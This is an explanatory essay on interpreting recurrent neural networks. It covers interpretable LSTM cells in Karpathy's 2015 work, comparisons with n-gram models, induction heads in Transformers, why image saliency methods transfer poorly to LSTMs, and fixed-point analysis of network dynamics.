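Karpathy's group chose the published cells by eye because they looked interpretable, whereas Zeiler and Fergus displayed a random subset of feature maps in each layer. The only estimate of how common such cells are comes from Karpathy's blog post. He wrote that about 5 per cent of cells, which would be 36 in a network of 723, had learned interesting and interpretable algorithms, and that a large portion did nothing he could interpret. He did not say what counted as interpretable, and nobody made an independent count.

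The quote cell's match with the quotation marks is unlikely to be luck, even with hundreds of cells to choose from. A cell that varied for unrelated reasons might happen to be high during one quotation and low after it, but it probably wouldn't change at the exact character where each quotation begins and ends. The line-length cell is convincing for the same reason, since it resets at every line break.

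It is harder to know what these cells did in the rest of the text. In their introduction, Karpathy and colleagues wrote that the cells "robustly identify" patterns such as line lengths, brackets and quotes, but they gave no error rates. Measuring these would have been easy for quotations, because a short program can find quotation marks. The program could mark each of the 300,000 test characters as inside or outside a quotation, and count how often the cell's state matched. The result would need a baseline, because if a quarter of the novel were dialogue, a cell that was always off would match 75 per cent of the time. The count would also show whether the cell came on outside quotations, such as in correspondence between people in the novel.

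The group also did not test whether the network used the cells. An ablation would set the quote cell to zero in the middle of a quotation and measure how far the probability of a closing mark fell. There is some reason to expect an effect, because training changes the weights only in directions that seem to lower the loss, and it seems unlikely that a cell would come to switch so precisely at quotation marks if its value had never helped a prediction. The group's comparison with models limited to the last 20 characters also suggests that the LSTMs used information from further back, but it compares whole networks rather than individual cells. If several cells carry the same information, removing one may change very little, and the cell with the clearest colours may not be the most influential. Researchers later took up both ablation and claims about single units, including a well-known unit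 that followed the sentiment of product reviews.

Karpathy called many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is large and spreads its information over many components. A map in the paper's supplement gives some idea of what one misses by looking only at single cells. The group took the whole vector tanh(c) at many points in *War and Peace* and placed similar vectors close together, much as Elman had clustered his hidden states. The states just after a space formed one group, and those just before a space formed another. The memory as a whole therefore contained information about whether a word was about to end, even if no single cell showed it.

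## What the LSTM predicted well and where it failed, 2015

A memory cell that tracks quotations is useful only if it improves the network's predictions, which Karpathy and colleagues examined in the second half of their paper. They compared the trained networks with models that use only the last few characters, then sorted the best network's errors by probable cause.

### Networks against tables of counts

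An n-gram model predicts the next character by counting which characters followed the same context in the training text. With three characters of context, if a space followed "the" 60 times out of 100, the model gives a space a probability of about 0.6 after "the". Longer contexts are more specific, but most strings of 20 characters in a new chapter never occurred in the earlier ones. The model then falls back on shorter strings, and a rule called smoothing sets how much weight each length gets. The model the Stanford group called a 20-gram model looks up the last 20 characters and cannot use anything earlier.

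| Model | Loss on *War and Peace* | Loss on the Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram, 1 character of context | 2.399 | 2.702 |
| n-gram, 4 characters | 1.314 | 1.213 |
| n-gram, 7 characters | 1.194 | 0.982 |
| n-gram, 20 characters | 1.195 | 0.889 |
| Best plain recurrent network | 1.239 | 1.116 |
| Best LSTM | 1.082 | 0.840 |
| Best GRU | 1.077 | 0.829 |

The best LSTM's loss was 0.113 lower than the 20-gram model's on the novel and 0.049 lower on the kernel. Because the loss is a natural logarithm, the LSTM gave the correct character a probability about 12 and 5 per cent higher, respectively, as a geometric mean. The 20-gram model filled 3 gigabytes, while the largest networks filled 11 megabytes. Plain recurrent networks did worse than the 20-gram model on both texts, although the group did not train them at the largest size.

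Karpathy and colleagues called the comparison "weak evidence" that the networks use information from more than 20 characters back, which seems right. On the novel, the n-gram loss stops falling at seven characters because longer strings are too rare to count reliably. The 20-gram model therefore misses much of the predictive information in 20 characters, and an LSTM might beat it just by making better use of the same 20. A non-recurrent network with a fixed window would have been a fairer comparison. The group trained some, but these networks began to overfit as the window grew. With six characters, the largest window tried, the loss on the novel was 1.321, worse than the 1.203 of the matching n-gram model.

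### Line breaks and closing braces

Better evidence comes from the characters that the LSTM predicted more accurately than the 20-gram model. For each character in the vocabulary, the group averaged the probability each model gave it wherever it occurred. On *War and Peace*, the LSTM's largest advantage was on the line break, followed by the space and the quotation mark.

The line break is a good test because its position depends on the previous break, about 70 characters back. When the last 20 characters contain no break, the 20-gram model has no information about the line's length except that it is at least 20 characters. A network that counts characters can give a break a very low probability at 30 characters and a substantial one at 68. It still can't predict the break with certainty, because the break also depends on whether the next word fits, and that word has not appeared yet. Counting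 may also explain the LSTM's advantage on spaces. Words in the file are separated by either a space or a line break, so a model that can rule out a break can give more probability to a space.

On the Linux kernel source code, the LSTM's ten best characters included the tab, the semicolon and several kinds of bracket. The 20-gram model did better mainly on capitals and digits, perhaps because these occur in names and constants that recur exactly, and a model based on counts predicts exact repeats well.

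Karpathy and colleagues looked most closely at the closing curly brace, which ends a block of code that may have begun hundreds of characters earlier. They sorted the closing braces in the test text by distance from the matching opening brace and compared the average probabilities that the LSTM and the 20-gram model assigned to them. The LSTM was only slightly better up to 20 characters, where the 20-gram model can still use the opening brace. Its advantage then grew up to a distance of about 60 characters. They described a slow decline beyond that point in the 2015 text, but wrote in the 2016 workshop version that the gap stayed roughly constant and that the LSTM perhaps had trouble keeping track of braces over longer distances.

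The LSTM clearly used information from outside the 20-character window, but that information may not have been the opening brace. In kernel code, a closing brace usually starts a line, one tab further left than the line above. A network that tracks the previous line's indentation can therefore predict a brace when the new line starts further left. The previous line often starts a few dozen characters back, too far for the 20-gram model but well within 60 characters. An advantage from indentation would depend little on how far back the block began, which would fit a curve that levels off.

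### Short patterns first

The group also used the fixed-window networks to study what an LSTM learns first. During the LSTM's first three epochs of training, they repeatedly compared its predictions with those of fully trained networks that used one, two, three or four characters. They measured the difference with the symmetric KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they disagree. The LSTM was closest to the one-character network at the very start, then to the two-, three- and four-character networks in turn. The group concluded that the LSTM gradually learns longer dependencies.

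Some of this would happen with any model that improves, because better models tend to resemble each other. But later work found the same sequence with different methods, and no other behavioural finding of 2015 has such broad later support. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that language models first fit the overall frequencies of words too closely, then the frequencies of pairs, before their predictions become more nuanced. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examines more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training, including Transformers, the design behind most large language models, and two modern alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. In all of them, the match with n-gram models of one to five words peaked in order from shortest to longest, and the match with the shorter ones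 fell as training continued.

### Sorting 140,000 errors

The group counted a character as an error if the network had given it a probability below 0.5. This standard is strict, because a correct character given 0.4 counts as an error even if every other character had a lower probability. The best LSTM made about 140,000 errors on the 330,000 test characters of *War and Peace*, or 42 per cent. Most of these were also errors for the n-gram and fixed-window models.

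The group then removed errors one category at a time, using rules they called oracles. Each oracle discounted all errors of one kind, to show how much a network would improve if it no longer made them.

| Oracle, in order of use | Errors it removes | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Short context | An n-gram model with 1 to 9 characters gives the right character more than 0.5 | 18% |
| Repeated words | The word already occurred in the recent text (second letter onwards) | 6% |
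| Rare words | The word occurred at most a few times in the training text | 9% |
| Start of a word | The character follows a space, quotation mark or line break | 37% |
| Punctuation and the rest | Everything else | about 30% |

The order of the oracles matters because one error can fit several categories. If the network misses the second letter of an unusual surname that also appeared 200 characters earlier, the repeated-words oracle removes the error because it is applied before the rare-words oracle. In the reverse order, it would count as a rare-word error. The group went from the categories they thought easiest to fix to the hardest. They acknowledged that another order would change each category's share of the errors, but published results only for this one.

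The short-context figure overstates how many errors could be fixed in practice, since it removes an error if any of nine models gets the character right, and nobody could know in advance which model to trust. Even so, about 25,000 errors on characters that simple counts could predict is a lot for the group's best LSTM. The largest category is less surprising, because choosing the next word after a space is harder than finishing a word that has already reached "becau".

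### Failing to reuse a name

The most interesting observation in the analysis came from the small repeated-words category. In the group's example, "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him," if the LSTM failed to predict the letters of the first "Mary", it nearly always failed on the second too, with almost the same pattern of errors. A reader who had just seen the name would find it much easier to predict the second time.

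Reusing a name demands more of a network's memory than tracking quotations. A quote cell stores one fact, and training can determine in advance which fact that is. For a name, the network must store a string it may never have seen and recover it letter by letter when its first letters appear again. An LSTM could do this in principle. The group noted that the second "Mary" became much easier to predict if the network kept training on the test text as it read. This technique, called dynamic evaluation, stores the name in the weights instead of the cells.

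Their claim that the LSTM does not learn to reuse recent words was too broad. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) studied a larger LSTM that predicted whole words. They deleted earlier occurrences of the word to be predicted and measured the change in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Perplexity rose by almost 9 per cent when the word had occurred within the last 50 words, so the network did copy from nearby text, but by just 2 per cent when the word had occurred only further back. Deleting all the distant text raised perplexity by 12 per cent. The network retained the general topic of the distant text but could rarely recover a particular word from it. The second "Mary" comes two words after the first, so this later network might well have predicted it.

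### Would a bigger network have helped?

Karpathy and colleagues repeated the analysis on their best small LSTM, which had about 50,000 weights, compared with 1.3 million in the large one. The small network made 184,000 errors, 44,000 more than the large one. Of that difference, 36,000 were short-context errors, 5,000 were in the unexplained remainder, and 3,000 were in the other categories. They took this as "some evidence" that further progress might need new architectures and not just larger networks.

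The 2015 version of "Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" overstates the result in its conclusion, which says that scaling up "almost entirely eliminates" short-context errors. The large network still made about 25,000 of them. The small one must have made about 61,000, so the increase in size removed about 60 per cent of them. The workshop version says only that larger models can significantly reduce such errors.

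The comparison was also likely to favour that category. The small network's loss was 1.442, worse than the 1.314 of a four-character n-gram model, so it still had many easy errors to fix. And because the short-context oracle was applied first, it was credited with every improvement that could have gone under more than one heading.

Another problem is that the larger LSTM trained on the same 2.6 million characters as the smaller one, and a larger network can't learn a rare name that its training text doesn't contain. Karpathy and colleagues said that more training text might help with rare words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) later measured how the loss of Transformers depends on model size and data. The loss fell predictably when both grew together, but with diminishing returns when either stayed fixed. By the paper's formula, a model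 26 times larger needs about 11 times as much text to avoid a penalty. The formula comes from much larger models and may not hold for a small LSTM, but it shows how little one can conclude about scale from a single novel.

### Attention and copying since 2015

The group also suggested that a new architecture might let the network attend to its recent history while making a prediction. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, relies on this idea. It divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps two vectors for every earlier token i, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. At each new token it computes a query q and takes a weighted average of the values, with weights proportional to exp(q·kᵢ). Tokens whose keys best match the query contribute most, however far back they are. The earlier text does not have to fit into a memory of fixed size, but storage and computation grow with its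 length.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how Transformers use this to copy. An attention head is one such lookup, and a layer has many. Two heads in different layers can complete a name together. Suppose "Mary" consists of the tokens "M" and "ary":

1. At every position, the earlier head records which token came just before. The position of "ary" now carries the information "preceded by M".
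2. When "M" appears again, the later head looks for positions that carry "preceded by M". It finds "ary" and raises the probability that "ary" comes next.

Olsson and colleagues call the later attention head an induction head. It predicts that the current token will be followed by the same token that followed it earlier in the text. The 2015 LSTM lacked this rule, which works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

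These heads formed abruptly, early in training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text, as measured by the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, which rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models improved at completing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name, but got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed nearly all the benefit of earlier text. Olsson and colleagues had only correlations for large models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports removing the 1 or 3 per cent of heads that best fit the description from widely used large models, and concludes that induction heads are essential for learning from examples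 in the prompt. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of head that copies whole words by meaning. When the token-copying heads were removed, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

Direct comparisons support the 2015 inference about architecture. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same large body of web text. The LSTMs did equally well on tokens near the start of a passage but could not match the Transformers on later ones, so more data and more weights had not fixed the weakness. Khandelwal and colleagues likewise found that changing the size of their LSTM did not change how far back it used context. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) compared attention with newer designs that do not use it. On average, 82 per cent of the gap in loss came from tokens that completed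 a rare pair of tokens already present in the text, though these made up only 6.4 per cent of tokens. On such tokens, an attention model with 70 million weights beat an attention-free one with 1.4 billion.

The other half of the inference, that larger networks would mostly fix local errors, has held up less well. Kaplan and colleagues later found that the loss of Transformers kept falling smoothly as size, data and computation grew, while details such as depth and width mattered little. They did not sort the gains by type of error, so their results don't show how much came from choosing the next word, the largest category of error in 2015.

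Recurrent networks have also improved. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM is competitive with Transformers, while its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) ran essentially the "Mary" test on four modern recurrent designs and a Transformer of similar size. At the first mention of a rare token, all five models had a loss of around 5.8. When the token appeared again within 511 tokens, after the same preceding token, the Transformer's loss was 1.79 and the recurrent models' losses were only 0.13 to 0.24 higher. At greater distances, the gap grew to between 0.52 and 0.85.

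Lindqvist and Orvieto then changed only the training. During the last fifth, they repeated sentences within the text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from long context. Together, these changes closed the gap on distant repeated pairs but made general prediction slightly worse. The result suggests that ordinary text provides too little training in copying for a recurrent network, an effect the 2015 group had not separated from the limits of the architecture. It doesn't show that better training would have fixed the 2015 LSTM, because Lindqvist and Orvieto's networks have much larger memories and update them differently.

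### From predictions back to cells

The LSTM that contained a line-length cell and a quote cell also had some of its largest advantages on line breaks and quotation marks, so information of this kind was affecting its predictions. This makes it less likely that the cells recorded things the network never used, which the coloured passages alone could not rule out.

But these comparisons test the network as a whole, so without an ablation they can't show whether the published line-length cell helps predict line breaks.

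Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, made this link in a Transformer, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they erased the model's representation of the number of characters since the last line break, the loss rose sharply where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. Replacing the internal values for a 42-character line with those typical of other lengths changed whether the model predicted a break. The count lay along a curve in six dimensions, each a combination of many units, so colouring the text by one unit at a time could have shown only part of it.

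## Why the image methods did not carry over to recurrent networks

By 2015, researchers could trace a unit in an image network back to the pixels with a deconvnet, a gradient or a synthesised image. For their LSTMs, Karpathy and colleagues instead coloured text by the values of the cells. In 2017, Ming, Cao and colleagues wrote in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* that the methods for convolutional networks were still difficult to adapt to recurrent ones.

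The difficulty comes partly from text, which affects any network that processes it, and partly from the equations of recurrent networks. The most instructive attempt to overcome both problems was a saliency-map experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, though one of their maps highlighted the wrong half of a sentence.

### Nothing lies between two characters

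Activation maximisation changes its input in small steps. If a pixel's brightness goes from 100 to 101, the result is still an image. But there is no character a small step away from "a". A character-level network receives "a" as a vector of zeros with a single 1, and gradient ascent might turn this into 0.8 of an "a", 0.5 of a "q" and −0.3 of a comma, which no text can contain. Ming and colleagues give this as the reason "these image-based methods fail to generalize" to words and characters.

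Rounding the result to the nearest real character may not help. Suppose the input gate of an LSTM cell opens only for "a", and the candidate is positive only for "b":

i = σ(10a − 5), g = tanh(5b),

where a and b are the input's entries for the two letters. A real "a" opens the gate when there is nothing to store, and a real "b" meets a closed gate. Starting from an empty cell, neither raises the cell's value above 0.01. An input with a 1 in both entries raises it to 0.99. Gradient ascent will head for this mixture, and whichever letter we round it to, the cell stays practically empty.

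Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, measured how far such a search strays from real text. They used GRUs trained on 566,435 image captions, which represented each word as an embedding, a learned vector of 1,024 numbers. After gradient ascent on the embeddings, the average cosine similarity between a resulting vector and the nearest real word was 0.24, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. When they replaced each vector with its nearest word, the phrases activated the units less than phrases found by searching the captions. So did the phrases from two searches over mixtures of words. Only a version that gradually forced the search to settle on single words produced phrases that activated the units more than those from the captions.

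Trying every possible text works only for very short ones. *War and Peace* uses 87 distinct characters, which can form 7,569 pairs and about 5 billion five-character strings. The quote cell held its value for about 230 characters, which is far too long for this approach.

Transformers that read text have the same problem. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) applies activation maximisation to BERT, a Transformer, by optimising vectors and then looking for words with similar embeddings. A recurrent network that reads sound or sensor data would not have this problem, because its inputs can change gradually.

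### A state vector has no layout

Neighbouring values in a feature map come from neighbouring parts of the image, so researchers can display the map as a small picture. Swapping two positions in the map would disrupt the next layer, whose filters combine neighbouring values. The components of an LSTM's hidden state, however, are in no particular order. If we swap cells 5 and 6, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network makes the same predictions.

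An early prototype of *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), a tool for exploring hidden states, showed the states as a heat map with a row for each component and a column for each word. This drew attention to relationships between adjacent rows, although the order of the rows is arbitrary. Heat maps also become unwieldy as the number of components grows. A heat map of the 723 cells in the *War and Peace* network would need 72,300 coloured squares for 100 characters of text. The group switched to a plot with one line per component, in which height shows the value.

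A recurrent network's hidden state has no spatial layout, which makes it hard to view as a whole, but researchers can still trace a unit back to its input. The fully connected layers of an image network have no layout either, and saliency maps work for them because the map covers the pixels rather than the layer. Text also has an order, so a method that traces a cell back to individual characters could show the result by colouring them.

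In a recurrent network, the closest equivalent to a feature map is a record of one cell's value over time. A feature map shows how one filter responds at every position in an image, and Karpathy and colleagues coloured passages of text to show how one cell responds at every position. But a filter's response depends only on its own patch of the image, whereas a cell's value also depends on all the text before it.

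### Sigmoids, tanh and products

The deconvnet can't run on an LSTM without new rules. It keeps only positive signals at each ReLU because a ReLU never outputs negative values. An LSTM's hidden states can be negative, and the sign of a cell is arbitrary, so the same rule would keep a quote cell's value in one network and erase it in another that makes identical predictions.

The equations of an LSTM also include no max pooling, so there are no switches. In experiments by Springenberg and colleagues, the deconvnet had failed without switches. Their guided backpropagation instead used the record of which ReLUs were on, but the LSTM's sigmoid and tanh functions have no off state to record.

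Multiplication also makes it hard to divide an output among its inputs. In a weighted sum, each input contributes a definite amount. If one adds 0.3 and another adds 0.1, those are their shares of the total of 0.4. But if a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 0.8, setting either one to zero removes the whole 0.4, so their shares measured this way add up to twice the total.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, call such products "intrinsically more difficult to handle" than sums. They defend a rule that gives all the credit to the signal and none to the gate, because gates are meant to control the flow of information rather than carry it. This rule can miss a gate's contribution. In the bracket cell built by hand earlier, the closing bracket acts only through the forget gate, so the rule would give it no credit for emptying the cell.

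The gradient needs no special rule for products. Backpropagation multiplies the signal passed to each factor by the value of the other factor, as it does in training. The gradient was therefore the only image method for tracing a unit back to a given input that researchers could apply to an LSTM unchanged.

### "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting"

Li and colleagues trained three networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of 11,855 sentences from film reviews with sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases. The networks were a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence forwards and backwards and joins the results. All three had 60-dimensional word embeddings and hidden layers, and a softmax turned the representation of the whole sentence into a label.

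The saliency formula is the one Simonyan's group had used for images, with word embeddings e in place of pixels:

saliency = |∂S_c/∂e|.

Here S_c is the score of the correct class c. When describing their pictures, Li and colleagues refer instead to the derivative of the loss, which would also depend on the scores of the other classes. The formula gives one value for each component of an embedding, so every word gets 60 values. The map measures sensitivity to changes that never occur in text. Slightly increasing the 17th component of the embedding for "hate" gives a vector that matches no word, whereas a slightly brighter pixel could occur in a real photograph.

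The saliency method still gave sensible results on simple sentences. For "I hate the movie", the plain recurrent network, the LSTM and the bidirectional LSTM all had high saliency on "hate" and less on the rest. The bidirectional LSTM had almost none on the other words, and the LSTM's map was more focused than the plain network's. In a longer sentence about a movie "I saw last night", "hate" still stood out even though seven or eight more steps followed it. The plain network also gave too much saliency to words unrelated to sentiment.

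The three networks differed most on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting":

| Network | Accuracy, five grades | Accuracy, positive or negative | Where saliency was high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 42.9% | 85.0% | Second clause only |
| LSTM | 46.9% | 87.0% | First clause |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 48.8% | 87.8% | "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting" |

The plain network's saliency map suggested that it had not retained the first clause, yet the network classified the whole sentence as very negative. When given only "though the plot is interesting", it confidently labelled the clause positive. The first clause had therefore determined the answer, despite its low saliency. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation when a network is highly non-linear.

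A network with a single hidden unit can reproduce this result. Suppose the first clause contributes x₁ = −3 and the second x₂ = 1, and negative outputs mean negative sentiment:

h₁ = tanh(x₁), h₂ = tanh(2h₁ + x₂).

h₂ is −0.76 with both clauses and +0.76 with the second clause alone. But the gradient of h₂ is 0.43 with respect to x₂ and only 0.008 with respect to x₁, so the second clause has about 50 times the saliency of the first. This is because the first clause's value, −3, is far out on the flat part of the tanh, where a small change has almost no effect. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a small change to the clause, but we wanted to know the effect of removing it. Nobody checked whether the same thing happened inside Li's network.

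This failure also weakens the group's conclusions from the other maps. They attributed the LSTM's success to a sharper focus on key words. But if the plain network can rely on a clause with almost no saliency, it may also ignore words with high saliency, and the same could be true of the LSTM. The evidence is also limited to three invented sentences, all containing "hate".

Another measure in the same paper scores each word by how far its embedding lies from the average embedding in the sentence. This measure also highlighted the sentiment words, although it uses no information about what the recurrent layer does with them. A map that highlights "hate" may therefore show only that training gave the word a distinctive embedding.

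The group also applied saliency to an autoencoder, a pair of LSTMs trained on 4 million English sentences to compress a sentence into a vector and then write it out again. As the network wrote each word, saliency was usually high around the same word in the input, but towards the end of the sentence it shifted to the words just written. When the network wrote "boring", saliency was higher on the preceding "plot" and "is" than on "boring" in the input. Li and colleagues inferred that the network relied less on the input as it went on. But "plot is" could just as well continue with "interesting", so the network must still use the input to reproduce "boring" reliably. The recent words also tend to have larger gradients because they are fewer steps away.

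### How distance and saturation hide a word

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argued that the saliency of early inputs fades in LSTMs as well. They derived a factor by which each step multiplies the gradient once the contributions through the weight matrices have died out:

o × (1 − tanh²(c)) × f.

The group's factor overstates how much of the signal is lost, because it applies the forget gate f, the output gate o and the slope of the tanh at every step. On the direct path between memory vectors, only f applies at every step, while o and the slope apply once, at the end. With f = 0.99, o = 0.5 and a memory value c = 1, the group's factor would leave about 0.00000015 of the signal after ten steps, whereas the direct path leaves 0.19.

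Arras and colleagues point out that early and late inputs to an LSTM can receive equal credit when the forget gates are at or near 1. Slightly lower gates prevent this over long distances.

Ismail's group found a strong bias towards recent inputs. They generated sequences of random noise, each with 100 steps of 100 features, and added 1 to certain features in a block of steps for one class or subtracted 1 for the other. When the block ran from step 30 to step 70, an LSTM classified 98.6 per cent of the sequences correctly. It must have used the block, because everything else was noise. Yet the overlap between its saliency map and the input was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure counts the noise as part of the input, so even the best network in the comparison scored only 0.124. The overlap was also zero when the block was in the first 30 steps, but that LSTM was right only 53.4 per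 cent of the time, so it may not have learned to use the block.

The group found the same bias in brain scans. An LSTM had to identify which task a person was doing from scans taken during the task and the rest period that followed. A network trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, but more than 70 per cent of the top tenth of inputs in the LSTM's saliency map came from that period. Removing those inputs reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 2 per cent, while removing the top tenth according to a modified network's map reduced it by 6 per cent.

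The bias depends partly on how the network is trained. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) reports the same pattern in ordinary LSTMs on similar artificial data, but a different training procedure removed it without changing the LSTM's design.

A saturated gate or candidate can make the gradient very small even for an input one step away. In the hand-built bracket cell, the opening bracket raises the cell from 0 to 0.99. If p is the input's entry for that bracket, the cell's gradient with respect to p is only 0.07 when p = 1. Doubling all the weights makes the cell switch more cleanly but reduces the gradient to about 0.001. The cells that look clearest in coloured text, because they switch fully on and off, can therefore have the least informative gradients.

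*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) showed that gradients can fail to identify the input an LSTM relies on. Hao set the weights of his LSTMs by hand, so he knew exactly how they worked. One network read a string of round and square brackets and predicted which closing bracket had to come next. It was always right, and its answer depended on the last unclosed bracket, but its candidate values were so saturated that the gradient was zero for every character. Hao's weights are more extreme than training would normally produce, though many gates in the upper layers of Karpathy's LSTMs also behaved almost like switches.

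Saliency was also blank for a network that checked whether a string contained more a's than b's, but for a different reason. Each position had one input entry for "a" and one for "b". Their gradients were equal and opposite, so they cancelled when Hao added them. Taking absolute values first, as Li and colleagues did, would have avoided this.

### No patch to crop

In an image network, researchers could find the photographs that activate a unit most and crop each one to the unit's receptive field. That field is a square 163 pixels wide for a fifth-layer unit in the 2012 network, but for an LSTM cell it is all the text read so far, so a short crop can leave out what activated the cell. For example, if a cell switches on at an opening quotation mark and stays on through the quotation, a crop of 20 characters from the middle of a long quotation would not contain that mark.

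According to Ming and colleagues, the change a word makes to the hidden state also depends on the previous state, and the gradients of hidden states are very sensitive to that previous state. For example, a quotation mark should switch a quote cell on if the cell is off, and off if it is on. They therefore measured the average change each word produces, which is more stable but obscures these differences.

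The strongest activations can also mislead, even with the full text in view. The line-length cell that Karpathy and colleagues found has its highest value at the start of a line and falls until the next line break. The test text has about 300,000 characters in lines of roughly 70, so it has more than 4,000 line starts, and the nine strongest activations would all come from them. Anyone who saw only those nine would probably call the cell a line-break detector.

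A real line-break detector would give the same nine examples but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose the counting cell starts at 1 and loses 0.02 per character:

| Characters since the line break | Counting cell | Line-break detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 60 | −0.2 | 0 |

With its sign reversed, the counting cell would have its strongest activations at the ends of the longest lines. A list of only those activations would make it look like a detector for long lines, because the two differ only at moderate and low values. Text coloured by activation avoids this mistake because it shows every value in the passage.

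Real examples also reflect the text they come from. In the captions that Poerner and colleagues used, the phrase that most activated the unit for predicting "race" was about horse racing. Their synthesised phrase also mentioned motorcycles and activated the unit more strongly (13.3 compared with 9.5). Few captions mention both horses and motorcycles, so a search of the captions could easily miss that the unit responds to both.

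Grammatical words can mislead in the same way. Another of their networks predicted the visual features of a scene from its caption. Real captions contain words such as "a" and "and", so the ones that activated the units most did too. The synthesised phrases rarely contained these words but activated the units more, which suggests that the network mostly ignored such words.

### What did transfer

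Researchers could still run a recurrent network on real text and look at its activations. Besides their saliency maps, Li and colleagues plotted the 60 components of each phrase's vector as coloured bars. Intensifiers such as "so much" and "incredibly" strengthened a few components. Negation reversed some, though less clearly. They also plotted whole vectors in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. Adding "but it is too long" to "I like the movie" moved the vector towards the negative region. Vectors for "I hate" sentences stayed negative even when a concession followed.

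In a separate plot of single words and short phrases, "not bad" was closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned a subtle property of English, namely that "not bad" is weaker than "good". But a network that simply treated "not" and "bad" as negative words would put "not bad" in the same place, so a phrase's position in a plot of activations doesn't show how the network processed the phrase.

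Deleting parts of the input also works on any network. Li's group found that the plain network's saliency map had failed by removing the first clause and seeing the label change. Hao compared deletion and saliency more systematically, using two LSTMs that detected certain pairs of letters, such as an "a" with a "b" anywhere after it. He repeatedly removed the letter with the highest score until no such pair remained. The best possible choices removed 42.7 per cent of the string on average. Occlusion, which scores each letter by how much the output changes when zeros replace it, removed 61.8 per cent for one network and 52.6 for the other. Saliency removed 97.8 and 96.0 per cent, about the same as removing letters at random.

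Occlusion can also give misleading scores. In "aacb", either "a" can pair with the "b", so covering just one changes nothing and both can score zero. In one of the two networks, replacing a letter with zeros also made the LSTM start again as if it had read nothing so far. The replacement had an effect of its own, like the grey square on a photograph. In Hao's task every string was a valid input, but deleting a word from an English sentence often makes it ungrammatical, and the network may handle it differently from normal text.

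Gradients can still be useful if researchers average many of them and test the results. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) used an LSTM language model adapted to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Their test was that if the model predicted a plural, a plural noun should get the highest score of any noun in the sentence so far. On newspaper text, scores from a single gradient passed in 45.2 per cent of cases, while random scores would have passed in about 53 per cent. Averaging the gradients over 30 slightly altered copies of the input raised the pass rate to 78.0 per cent, and averaging them instead over 100 steps between a blank input and the real one raised it to 81.6 per cent.

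Recurrence was only part of the problem, since a single gradient passed in just 55.1 per cent of cases for a Transformer, which has no recurrence. But when the task was to predict a pronoun's gender after a passage of several hundred words, the gradient passed in 28.8 per cent of cases for the LSTM and 67.4 per cent for the Transformer. Ding and Koehn suspected that recurrence weakens the gradient over such distances.

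Even a method that finds the right noun can give unstable maps. On simpler artificial sentences, averaging over altered copies passed the test 95.0 per cent of the time. But when Ding and Koehn replaced the nouns with others of the same grammatical number, the correlation between the old and new scores was only about 0.5. They recommend testing a saliency method on the model under study before drawing conclusions from its maps, because even removing a layer could change the results considerably.

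## Methods built for recurrent networks, 2013 to 2026

A saliency map scores each word's influence on the output, but it doesn't show how a recurrent network's hidden state changes from one word to the next. Sussillo and Barak had already found a way to study such changes in *Opening the Black Box* (2012). They treated a trained network as a dynamical system, a rule that moves a state from point to point, and searched for the points where the state stops moving.

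### States that stay where they are

A network with one hidden unit and no input, updated by hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁), has fixed points at 0, about 0.957 and about −0.957, where h stays the same from one step to the next. Linearisation replaces the curve with its tangent line at a fixed point to show how the state behaves nearby. At 0 the slope is 2, so a small displacement doubles at every step and the state moves away. At the other two the slope is about 0.17, so a displacement of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.017 in one step. The unit therefore settles at one of two values and can store one bit. An added input would change the stored bit only if it pushed the state past 0.

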